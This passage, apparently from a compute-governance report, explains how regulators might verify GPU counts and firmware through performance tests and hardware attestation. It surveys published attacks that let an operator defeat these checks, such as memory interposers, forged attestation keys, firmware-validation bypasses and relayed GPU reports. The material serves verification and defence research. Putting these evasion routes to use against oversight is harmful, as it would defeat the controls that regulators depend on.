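**A passed performance test shows that at least the tested capacity was available to respond, but it can't rule out additional capacity.** An operator can always hide capacity by slowing a chip down, leaving part of a drive unused or keeping a GPU out of the test, but it can't exceed what its hardware allows.

An export-control agency often wants to confirm that a company has at least a certain amount of hardware. To check that a company still has 1,024 H100s, the agency could place a different 60 GB dataset on each GPU and challenge all of them at once. Prompt answers would show that the company has access to about 61 TB of fast GPU memory. If the company had sold 200 of the GPUs, it would have to replace about 12 TB of that memory to pass.

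The replacements don't have to be H100s. A newer GPU with 192 GB of memory could hold three of the datasets and read them faster. To prevent this, Monfared and colleagues suggest a "fingerprint" based on the small rounding errors that each GPU model makes in a fixed calculation. The GPU uses the fingerprint to scramble the test data. But the errors are the same for every GPU of the same model, so an operator could presumably calculate the fingerprint on one real H100 and give it to the newer chips. They describe the fingerprint as an additional signal and don't claim that it is secure.

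The fingerprint is not meant to detect outsourcing to identical hardware, which Monfared and colleagues consider acceptable for their purposes. In export control, failing to detect it would be a serious gap. The challenge and the answer are small enough for the operator to forward anywhere. A signal needs about 100 ms to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre and back. If the verifier set the time limit at the midpoint of the 350 ms gap, an H100 on another continent could answer in time.

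The GPUs answering the challenges could even be the ones the company sold, if the buyer agreed to keep the test data on them. With 60 GB occupied and a challenge every two minutes or so, the buyer would lose much of the chips' value. If the verifier tested only once a year on an announced date, the buyer would lose only a few minutes of use.

Performance tests can show that a site has at least a certain number of GPUs, but a treaty inspector enforcing a limit of 1,024 GPUs needs a maximum, which more testing doesn't provide. A minimum for the tested part sets a maximum for the rest only if the verifier independently knows the total. For a single GPU, the published specification can supply that total, so 60 GB of test data in an 80 GB memory leaves at most 20 GB for anything else on that chip. No published specification gives the number of GPUs in a building, so the inspector would have to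 establish the total by other means, such as a physical search.

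## How does attestation rooted in hardware work?

In hardware-rooted attestation, each chip signs its measurements with its own secret key, and a verifier who has the matching public key can tell which chip signed. A performance test can't identify the chip, because any machine that is fast enough can pass. Hardware-rooted attestation works only if nobody can change the code that takes the first measurement and altered firmware can't sign with the key.

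### Secure boot and measured boot

In secure boot, each piece of code checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece and stops if the signature is invalid. This keeps unapproved code from running even if nobody ever inspects the machine. In measured boot, each piece of code hashes the next piece, records the hash and runs the code whatever the hash is. A verifier can then check the recorded hashes remotely.

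If an operator reinstalls an old firmware version with a known flaw, secure boot alone would accept it because the manufacturer signed it when it was new. A verifier needs the recorded measurement to identify the old version and can then reject it. Manufacturers can also restrict downgrades. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades to version 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported once a Hopper system used for confidential computing has firmware 1.8.0 or later.

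*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that once secure boot has loaded a GPU's firmware, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. It describes attestation as an extra step, without which the machine's owner has to assume that the hardware vendors "did the right thing".

### One GPU from power-on

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs start. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the process for the H100 by monitoring the driver's messages to the chip and comparing them with patents and other public material. The sequence is roughly as follows:

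1. The Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, runs boot code from read-only memory. This code checks NVIDIA's signature on the processor's own firmware. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks it as well.
2. The driver places two more pieces of firmware in the server's main memory. It sends the security processor the address of the first piece, along with its hash, public key and signature.
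3. The security processor copies this first piece into the GPU, checks its signature and starts it.
4. The first piece then loads and checks the second, GSP-RM, which manages the GPU while it is running.
5. The GPU combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, and derives the key that will sign its evidence.

The operator controls the driver in step 2, but the driver only delivers the firmware. If the operator changes a single byte of the firmware, the signature check in step 3 or 4 should fail.

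Some details remain uncertain. The information about the order in which the processors start comes from an NVIDIA engineer's forum post, and NVIDIA's talks and patents differ on which internal processor handles attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* argues that which processor handles it makes no difference to security, because both are inside the part of the chip that the user already has to trust.

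### A key that depends on the firmware

Step 5 follows an idea called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. DICE derives a device secret from a secret in the chip and the hash of the first changeable code:

device secret = F(chip secret, H(first changeable code))

Here H is a hash function and F is a function that nobody can compute without the chip secret. The unchangeable boot code reads the chip secret, hashes the next piece of code and computes the device secret. It then blocks access to the chip secret until the next reset and passes on only the device secret.

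If an operator alters the first changeable code, its hash changes, so the altered code receives a different device secret. Keys derived from that secret won't match the certificate for the approved version. The altered code can't calculate the approved version's secret because it can no longer read the chip secret.

DICE also helps after an attacker exploits a flaw in approved firmware and steals its device secret. When the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the new code has a new hash and therefore a new device secret, which the attacker can't derive from the old one. The verifier can then stop accepting keys from the flawed version.

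The H100 has an attestation key that changes with its firmware, as in DICE, and a permanent device identity key. The identity key is burned into the chip during manufacture and, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, only the GPU's secure processor can use it. The GPU signs a certificate for its attestation key with its identity key, so a regulator should be able to recognise the same GPU after a firmware update.

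The complete chain has five certificates, each used to verify the next: NVIDIA's root certificate, a certificate for the GPU model, one used in manufacturing, the individual GPU's identity certificate, and its attestation certificate. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the other three. A malicious driver could supply a fake root certificate with a fake chain beneath it, so the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's.

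### From the nonce to the verdict

The verifier sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The report also includes the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier uses to select reference values. NVIDIA's *Attestation Suite Architecture Overview* names the software or service for each step.

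| Step | NVIDIA software or service | Possible reason for a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the report and certificates | Attestation SDK, through NVML and the driver | The GPU is missing or doesn't support attestation |
| Check the nonce, signature and certificates | Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) or a local verifier | Someone replayed, altered or invented the report |
| Check for revoked certificates | Certificate revocation service (OCSP) | NVIDIA has withdrawn its trust in a key |
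| Fetch signed reference values | Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service | NVIDIA has no approved values for that version |
| Compare the measurements with the reference values | NRAS or a local verifier | The GPU has different firmware or settings |
| Return the result | NRAS, as a signed token | The service is unavailable |

The evidence still passes through NVML, which an administrator can replace with a false library. This matters less than it did for the inventory, because a false library doesn't have the GPU's key and so can't sign a report.

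A GPU with old firmware can still pass attestation, because the verifier uses the GPU's attestation report to determine which reference values to fetch. If the GPU has an old approved version, the verifier fetches the values for that version, and they match. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate behind those values, but unless it does, a regulator who wants up-to-date firmware has to set a minimum version and check it separately.

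NVIDIA runs NRAS inside an attested enclave and signs the results so that others can check that they haven't been changed. The service also collects the GPU's unique identity and the IP address that sent the evidence. This could help NVIDIA notice when a GPU's evidence arrives from an unexpected network, although an operator can hide the network with a proxy.

Intel's Trust Authority service can check a server's processor and GPUs together (Intel, 2026). It checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Intel can also use a local verifier, but that still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status. A second verifier therefore doesn't provide a fully independent check of the GPU.

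Each request to Intel's service can cover up to eight GPUs, so one round for the example cluster would take 128 requests. If NRAS is unavailable, the service returns an error instead of a result. A regulator would need a rule for missing results, because an outage looks much like an operator who has stopped cooperating.

### What does a pass establish?

Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, the result confirms that the nonce matched, the signature was valid, the certificates were good and the measurements matched the reference values. It also reports that secure boot was on and debugging was off, and gives each GPU a different identity number. None of the fields covers the GPU's location, the work it is doing or the rest of the server.

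**A valid result shows that an authentic key signed these measurements after the verifier sent its nonce.** To conclude that the GPU started with approved firmware, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the chip and that the boot code took the measurements correctly. Researchers have broken comparable assumptions in other products ("How has hardware-rooted attestation been broken?"). Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to stop.

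The device certificates in Intel's sample don't expire until the year 9999, so if someone extracts a GPU's key, NVIDIA would have to discover this and revoke the certificate. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in late 2027, so a verification scheme that runs past then would need NVIDIA to keep renewing them.

Firmware can pass attestation and still have flaws. If NVIDIA publishes firmware with a bug, every GPU running that firmware will produce the approved hash. An attacker who exploits the bug after start-up may also leave the measurement unchanged. The hardware lock should stop the attacker from overwriting the loaded code, but the attacker may be able to misuse code already there, as in return-oriented programming.

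The signature doesn't show where the chip is either. An operator in one country could forward the nonce to a GPU in another and return a valid answer, since the ordinary check has no tight deadline. But a different GPU, even one of the same model, can't answer in that GPU's place because it has a different key. This is a major advantage over SAGE and the memory tests.

An operator who had sold 200 of its 1,024 GPUs would need signatures from those same 200 chips, or their keys. The buyer could still help by providing the signatures, and this would require very little of the buyer's hardware, because signing takes far less time and memory than holding 60 GB of test data. Like performance tests, attestation gives only a minimum count, so the building may contain other chips.

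Attestation can also conflict with workload monitoring. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a GPU in full confidential-computing mode disables its performance counters, because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A verifier therefore couldn't use those counters as evidence of the workload in the mode that best protects the customer's data. However, NVIDIA's current SDK can attest supported GPUs outside that mode.

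In confidential-computing mode, a GPU can't run a workload until someone marks it as ready. NVIDIA leaves that decision to the user or the management software, so the verifier learns that an attestation check failed, but the operator may still be able to use the chip.

### How a server records its start-up

A server's main processor runs a longer sequence of code than a GPU does, from system firmware and its settings through a bootloader to the operating system. Many servers keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with special registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to one of these registers. It can only give the TPM a measurement, and the TPM updates the register with the rule:

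new = H(old || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the old value and the measurement before hashing them. A toy version of the rule shows why this helps. Use two-digit numbers, join them into a four-digit number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder:

| Code measured | Measurement | Old value joined to measurement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 00 |
| System firmware | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
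| Settings | 17 | 4117 | 43 |
| Bootloader | 62 | 4362 | 94 |

The verifier expects 94. If the operator alters the system firmware so that its measurement is 42, the values become 42, 46 and 06, even though the settings and bootloader haven't changed. One final number therefore reflects every measurement and their order.

Malware that starts later can't remove the record of an earlier change, but it can add more measurements. In the toy version, it could add a measurement of 76 to get 94, the remainder that 0676 leaves. Real TPMs use cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-384, and nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result with these functions.

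To report the result, the TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce, producing a signed statement called a quote. The server also sends a log of the individual measurements, which doesn't need its own signature. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log and checks that they match the signed ones.

The TPM doesn't inspect the code. If the first piece of code sends it a false measurement, the rest of the chain will be consistent with the false value. So the code that takes the first measurement has to be part of the root of trust.

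### Six signatures from one switch tray

In NVIDIA GB200 racks, the GPUs connect through switch trays. Each tray is itself a computer, with a processor, a BMC and two NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the signed evidence from its network products, including this tray.

| Part that signs | What it measures | Who can collect the evidence |
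|---|---|---|
| BMC's root of trust | BMC firmware | BMC or switch operating system |
| FPGA's root of trust | Configuration of the FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits | BMC or switch operating system |
| Processor's root of trust | System firmware | BMC or switch operating system |
| First NVSwitch's root of trust | Switch firmware | BMC or switch operating system |
| Second NVSwitch's root of trust | Switch firmware | BMC or switch operating system |
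| TPM | Operating system bootloaders and some system firmware settings | Switch operating system only |

The first five use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one part of a computer request certificates and signed measurements from another. On this tray, each root of trust is a separate chip that protects one component.

Each protected component has two memory chips for its firmware image, and its root of trust measures both. If it measured only the copy in use, an operator could keep an altered version on the other chip and switch to it later. The root-of-trust chip also measures its own firmware. NVIDIA's reference values assume that the two copies of a component's firmware are identical, so a tray may temporarily fail attestation during an update.

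A server with GPUs has even more parts to check. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists two processors, four GPUs, four ConnectX-8 network cards, a BlueField-3 data processing unit and nine drives for one tray of the newer GB300 system. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes two attestation targets for the data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processor. One target covers the unit's main processor and network hardware, and the other covers its own BMC. The GPUs, network cards and data processing unit could therefore provide ten separate pieces of evidence for one tray, before the verifier checks the processors, drives or the tray's BMC.

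Some older equipment, such as ConnectX-7 network cards, also supports attestation. If the example cluster has these cards, they could sign evidence about their firmware. Fleet Intelligence doesn't collect this evidence, so the verifier would need other software.

### Why can't the BMC forge the evidence?

The verifier connects to the switch tray's BMC through Redfish and requests a component's measurements. The BMC forwards the request and the nonce to that component's root-of-trust chip, which signs the measurements. The BMC then returns the result to the verifier. NVIDIA states that only the attesting components have access to their private keys, so the BMC never handles them.

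Malware that controls the BMC can block the evidence but can't forge it without a signing key. If it changes a hash in the report, the signature no longer matches. If it sends last week's clean report, the nonce is wrong. It could refuse to answer or leave a component off the list, but a verifier that expects five SPDM signatures would notice that it had only four.

The verifier has to supply the nonce itself. If a request through the switch operating system's interface doesn't include one, the BMC generates it. A compromised BMC could then return an old report, and the verifier couldn't tell that the report's nonce was old.

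A compromised BMC could also forward the request to another tray, where the same type of component would return a genuinely signed report of approved firmware. The verifier would then accept a report about the wrong tray unless it had a record of which key belongs to which tray. NVIDIA's reference values can't provide that record because they leave out serial numbers and other details that differ between devices. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no reference value, so a verifier who only follows that guidance could miss a component that someone had swapped for another genuine one.

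The signed measurement of the BMC's own firmware would have helped against malware like iLOBleed, which pretended to install an update and then displayed a false version number. The root-of-trust chip hashes the stored firmware directly, so the displayed number doesn't affect the hash. But malware that exploits a flaw and runs only in the BMC's working memory might not change the stored firmware or its hash.

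A mismatch may also be hard to interpret. According to session notes that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published for an October industry conference, BMC firmware comes as one large signed image, and current attestation covers the whole image at once. A verifier can tell that the image differs from the approved one, but not which part differs. Speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense proposed measuring each software package separately.

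### Drives that can attest

The example cluster's 1,024 drives leave a large gap in its evidence because they come with ordinary self-reports. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype from the US standards agency NIST that included three 18 TB Seagate Exos X18 hard drives. Seagate supplied one software interface for authenticating the drives and another for attesting to their firmware.

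This kind of attestation could detect altered firmware, such as Zaddach and colleagues' backdoor, if the drive measures its firmware before running it. It would be less useful against an operator who understates a drive's capacity by configuring a small namespace, because the firmware and its hash would stay the same. The verifier would also need a signed statement of the drive's full capacity to detect this.

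The NIST project also addressed swapped parts. Manufacturers stored signed records in each computer that linked its attributes to its identity, and the buyer compared those records with what the computer contained. Monitoring software could then look for component swaps and firmware changes. A compute verifier could use a similar record to tell which network card or drive belongs in which server. Diamond and colleagues caution that the guide includes proof-of-concept tools that were not yet commercial products in December 2022.

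### Open designs and their use in 2026

Most roots of trust are secret designs, so a verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's account of how they work. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes a root of trust whose specification, hardware designs and firmware are public. It uses a DICE-based certificate chain, and chip makers can build it into processors, GPUs, drives and other data-centre devices. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA started the Caliptra project in 2022.

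*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, puts the complete system at 1,640,145 logic gates. At about four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01% of the roughly 80 billion transistors in an H100, so its size is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for large chips.

Version 2.1 added a system that Microsoft developed with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm to manage the keys of self-encrypting drives. The system supports attested erasure. A drive can make all its data unreadable by destroying the encryption key, so a signed statement that it has done so could replace filling the drive with random data, which is slow. The verifier would have to trust that the drive had encrypted everything and that no copy of the key remained.

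Public designs also let outsiders look for flaws. Caspia Technologies (2026) announced that it had found 10 critical items and more than 50 high-priority findings in Caliptra, after analyzing over 300,000 lines of hardware code. Caspia sells the tool it used and described only one type of problem in detail, so it is unclear how many of the findings an attacker could exploit. That problem concerned fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip, for example by briefly changing its voltage, to make it skip a check. Fault injection is a greater concern when the operator is the adversary, because the operator has physical access to the chips.

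Speakers from Google and AMD presented another proposal at the October conference, a specification that would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates on a device. The device would link the new key to its existing attested identity and measurements. A regulator might be able to install its own certificate during an inspection and use it to recognise the device later, even if the manufacturer stopped providing certificates. Early users can already build this on SPDM, and the speakers expected open designs such as Caliptra to adopt it.

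It is hard to tell how widely manufacturers had deployed Caliptra in 2026. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no products. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells technology for use with Caliptra, wrote in October that its technology was in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a leading maker of BMC chips. It also mentioned, without naming them, some networking chips and security systems from several large memory manufacturers. These are a supplier's claims about its customers and don't show how many of the chips are in working data centres.

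OpenTitan, another open root of trust, has a clearer record of deployment. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow* reported that Google had begun shipping it in Dell Chromebooks and planned to use it in its own data centres in 2026. OpenTitan's July plans for the next version mentioned only the Chromebooks as shipping products (OpenTitan, 2026). None of these announcements identifies a data-centre GPU with an open root of trust, so a verifier checking an H100 or a Blackwell GPU still relies on NVIDIA's closed design.

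## How has hardware-rooted attestation been broken?

A signed report is reliable only if the code that checks new firmware works correctly and no one but the manufacturer can make a signature that the code accepts. The root of trust also needs accurate information about the rest of the machine, and its signing key has to stay in the chip. Researchers have found that each of these assumptions failed in some widely used products.

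Most of the published attacks are on server processors rather than GPUs. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are confidential-computing features that encrypt the memory of a "confidential virtual machine" and sign a measurement of the software it starts with. A compute verifier could use either feature to run a monitoring program that the operator can't alter. The verifier may also need such a feature to trust the GPUs, because NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode works only with a processor that has one.

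### Flaws in the code that checks firmware

Supermicro, a large server maker, signs its BMC firmware, and the BMC checks the signature before installing an update. In January 2025, Supermicro released a fix for a flaw that could let an altered update pass this check. That September, Anton Ivanov (2025) reported in *Broken Trust* that the firmware security company Binarly had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the fix for that second flaw was also incomplete and could be bypassed. A verifier that required only the January 2025 fix would have accepted BMCs that could still install altered firmware.

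The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 out of 10 for the two flaws from September, both medium. But the official record for one of them, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), rates its technical impact as total, while listing no known exploitation. Binarly warns that an attacker could trick the BMC's administrator into installing malicious firmware, which would survive a restart of the BMC and give access to the server's main operating system. In compute governance, the operator is the administrator and could install such firmware deliberately.

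These flaws defeat secure boot, but measured boot might still expose the altered firmware. If a separate chip hashes everything in the BMC's firmware memory, as on NVIDIA's switch trays, the result won't match the reference value. A hash that covers only the parts the flawed check examined may still match.

Supermicro could replace its checking code, but NVIDIA had no such option with the Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch games console. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the chip's boot code, which was in read-only memory. No update could repair consoles already sold, and some owners used the flaw to run software that Nintendo had not approved. The Tegra is a mobile chip, and its flaw doesn't carry over to the H100. But a comparable flaw in a data-centre GPU would let owners falsify the evidence their chips send to the verifier until the chips were replaced.

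### A signature that fitted the wrong code

When a manufacturer signs an update, it usually signs a short hash of the update. The signature is safe only if nobody can make a second update with the same hash. Microcode is the lowest layer of instructions in a processor and controls how it carries out ordinary programs. Google's researchers, quoted in Openwall (2025), found that AMD's processors hashed microcode updates with CMAC, a function unsuited to this purpose.

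CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody has changed a message, but anyone who knows the key can construct different data that gives the same result. Every processor that checks an update has to contain the key, so the processor's owner may be able to learn it. AMD's genuine signature on one update can then also be valid for microcode that AMD has never seen.

The flaw, known as EntrySign, requires administrator rights but no special equipment. The first list of affected processors covered AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that AMD added Zen 5, including its server chips, the following month.

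AMD rated the threat to confidential virtual machines as high and released microcode that blocks the malicious updates. Some servers also need new security firmware so their attestation reports can show that the fix is in place. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warned in April that updating the operating system is not enough, because the complete fix needs a system firmware update from the server maker. A compute verifier can't count on the operator to install that update, so it has to check the attestation report for the fix.

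### False information about the machine

A root of trust can sign a false statement even when its code and key are sound, because it relies on other parts of the server for information about the machine. BadRAM, an attack published in December 2024, exploits the configuration chip that reports each memory module's size.

Suppose a 32 GB memory module reports its size as 64 GB. The processor will accept addresses up to 64 GB, but those in the upper half lead to the same memory cells as those in the lower half. If the processor protects data at an address near 8 GB, the operator can reach it through an address near 40 GB. The researchers used duplicate addresses like these to interfere with the table in which an AMD processor records who owns each part of memory, and got around SEV-SNP's attestation. They told SecurityWeek that the equipment cost less than $10.

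*Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published by AMD, lists the company's third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected and notes that an administrator may not need physical access if the memory module's configuration chip is unlocked. AMD recommended modules with locked chips and released firmware that searches for duplicate addresses when the server starts. One bit in the signed attestation report shows whether the search finished without finding any, so a remote verifier can require a clean result.

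Since then, researchers have published several attacks on SEV-SNP that need only software. Two of them interfere with how the processor sets up its protections. *RMPocalypse* compromises the whole memory-ownership table by overwriting 8 bytes of it at the right moment. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, redirects messages inside the processor so that its security co-processor sets up the system incorrectly without detecting the problem. Tom's Hardware reports that this second attack worked every time.

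The operator normally controls everything these attacks require. The hypervisor is the software that runs a server's virtual machines.

| Attack on AMD SEV-SNP | Published | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Hypervisor | Forge attestation values, read and change protected memory |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Host server | Run code inside a confidential virtual machine |
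| Fabricked | April 2026 | Host software | Forge attestation reports, read and change protected memory |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Hypervisor | Read protected memory |
| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor and system firmware | Forge attestation reports, read and change protected memory |

StackWarp is a problem for verifiers because the processor can correctly attest the software that a virtual machine started with, and the operator can then make the virtual machine run other code. CISPA, the German research institute where the discoverers work, lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025, before the attack became public. One of the researchers advised operators to consider turning off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once, for virtual machines with especially high integrity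 requirements.

The fixes for the November attacks were less complete when the attacks were published. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD had security firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Operators could therefore read about Mior before their server makers had the full fix.

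A verifier can reliably reject reports from old firmware only if the reported version number is true. AMD's signing key is derived partly from the firmware version, much as in DICE, so a processor with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign as an updated one. This protection lasts only as long as the secret used to derive the keys stays in the chip.

### Listening to the memory

Memory modules sit in slots outside the processor, so data travels to them over wires that someone with physical access can reach. The processor encrypts the data before sending it, but three attacks from autumn 2025 showed that the encryption on current servers doesn't withstand an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot.

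Battering RAM uses the interposer to redirect memory addresses while the server is running, so once AMD's start-up check has finished, it can create the duplicate addresses that BadRAM relied on. According to Keysight (2025), the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and substituted it while a backdoored one was starting. The security processor found a valid hash and attested the backdoored machine as genuine. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers work, says the attack leaves no trace and suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out.

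WireTap is a passive attack that exploits Intel's deterministic server encryption, in which the same data at the same address always looks the same after encryption. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats and gradually build a dictionary of what each encrypted value means. When signing, the processor may look up values in a small table, with each choice depending on a few bits of the secret key. If each look-up revealed four bits, 64 look-ups would reveal a 256-bit key. WireTap could obtain the attestation keys of Intel SGX, which SAGE's verifier relies on, in this general way.

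Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Keysight noted on 22 October that they did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 or to Intel TDX. TEE.fail, an attack published six days later, applied to both.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer set-up for less than $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They attacked a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel uses to certify attestation. The key let them sign attestation data on any computer for virtual machines that were unprotected or didn't exist. They also recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 server, which has an extra feature for hiding encrypted data from the hypervisor.

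Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, after which neither Intel's nor AMD's protections can be trusted on that machine. The attacker must both control the server's operating system and insert an interposer.

### A genuine GPU report from the wrong computer

TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation, although it didn't break a GPU. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running workloads without any hardware protection. They didn't need to extract a GPU's key or forge its signature. **They presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.**

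A verifier normally relies on the server's processor to link a GPU's report to a particular server. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on many servers, uses the processor as the trust anchor for GPU attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks a signed statement from the processor together with the GPU's report.

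The processor's statement shows which software the confidential virtual machine started with. That software sets up an encrypted session with the GPU in its server and collects the report. The report itself doesn't identify the server, but a verifier that trusts the software can also trust that the report came from that GPU.

An operator with a stolen Intel attestation key can forge the processor's attestation report. The operator's software can then forward the verifier's nonce to a GPU elsewhere and return the GPU's signed response. Both signatures are valid and the nonce is fresh, even though no single protected system produced both pieces of evidence.

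Suppose that only one of the 128 servers in the example cluster contains GPUs, and that it has eight. If the operator relayed those GPUs' reports for every server, a verifier that only counted passes would count 1,024 GPUs. The verifier can catch this by recording each GPU's identity and checking for duplicates. But relayed reports would still let the operator misstate where a GPU is and what is using it. For example, the verifier might believe that an attested monitoring program controls a GPU when the operator is using that GPU for an undeclared training run.

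One remedy is for the processor to include the GPU's identity in the statement it signs. This works only while the processor's key is secret, because whoever holds the key can sign a statement that names any GPU. During a visit, inspectors could instead record which GPU keys belong to which servers. That record wouldn't depend on the processor's key, but the operator could move the GPUs after the inspectors left.

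Fleet Intelligence's attestation records include no signed statement from the server's processor, so an operator could presumably relay a GPU's report without an interposer or a stolen key.

### How much do outsiders know about the GPU?

Nobody appears to have published a case of extracting the attestation key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. One reason may be that the GPU's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker can't insert an interposer into a memory slot. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes opening the package as technically challenging and likely to ruin the chip.

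Another possible reason is that outsiders have had little to examine. NVIDIA has published the source code of part of its driver and of its attestation tools, but most of the software and firmware behind the GPU's confidential mode is closed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested how much of an H100 the server can still reach in this mode. The researchers read the roughly 4.2 million locations in the 16 MB window that gives the server access to the GPU's control registers. About 8% of the locations returned non-zero values with the mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of the registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of those 1,042 would be useful to an attacker, and they asked NVIDIA to explain them.

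They also watched the commands that the driver sends to the GPU. The contents were encrypted, but most of the information used to manage the command queue was not. A malicious server could change that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. An attested GPU might then do something slightly different from what the attested software specified. This would weaken evidence about a workload, but it wouldn't let the operator forge an attestation report.

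The team reported its findings to NVIDIA. It could test only one GPU at a time because its system didn't support confidential mode across multiple GPUs. The path that CUDA programs use to send data remains an open question because much of that software is closed. The public evidence on the H100 is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a few tests by people who could not see most of the design.

### "Out of scope"

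Intel and AMD accept that the attacks on memory traffic work, but say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the same answer about Battering RAM.

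This position is reasonable when the customer is renting from a large cloud provider. The customer mainly fears hackers, other tenants and the occasional dishonest employee, and the provider's guards and locks keep most of them away from the memory slots. The provider would also lose a lot of business if customers caught it attaching interposers to its own servers. Stronger encryption can also limit how much memory is protected. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise that limit from 512 MB to 1 TB.

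Chuang and colleagues object that many applications use these products because they don't want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. **The problem is worse in compute governance, because the vendors rely on the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, and here the operator is the suspected attacker.** It owns the building, employs the guards and can open a server at any time. A company with 1,024 data-centre GPUs can also easily afford a $1,000 interposer.

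The verifier can make the attack more laborious by recording the processors' certificates, which would reveal whether one stolen Intel key had signed for all 128 servers. The operator would then need a separate key for each server, but it could reuse the equipment. At three minutes each, the attacks would take less than seven hours, not counting the time to open and restart the servers. The operator could also carry them out before the servers entered the inspected building, so that cameras around the racks would not record them.

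Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners identify which platform certificates belong to them. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check that a processor is in a trusted cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors in secure locations. Both measures help a customer distinguish a reputable cloud provider from a stranger with a server at home, but they don't help an inspector who suspects the cloud provider.

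Better memory encryption would address the problem more directly. Intel offers an optional integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, which it says adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But that mode may not be enough against DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026. According to The Hacker News, DDRop's interposer costs less than $200 to build and works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The interposer silently discards some of the data the processor tries to store, so the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. An integrity check could accept the old value because it was valid when the processor wrote it.

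The processor would also need to check that the data is the latest version. These designs omit this guarantee, called freshness, so that they can cover large amounts of memory. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors. Existing servers will therefore probably remain vulnerable to interposers until the operator replaces them.

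## Which assumptions must hold before governance can rely on attestation?

A valid attestation report supports a claim about a cluster only if nine assumptions also hold. They concern the chip that signed the report, the rest of the building, and the people who approve firmware and revoke keys. A verifier can test most of them, though often only by visiting the site or taking chips apart.

### The chip and its keys

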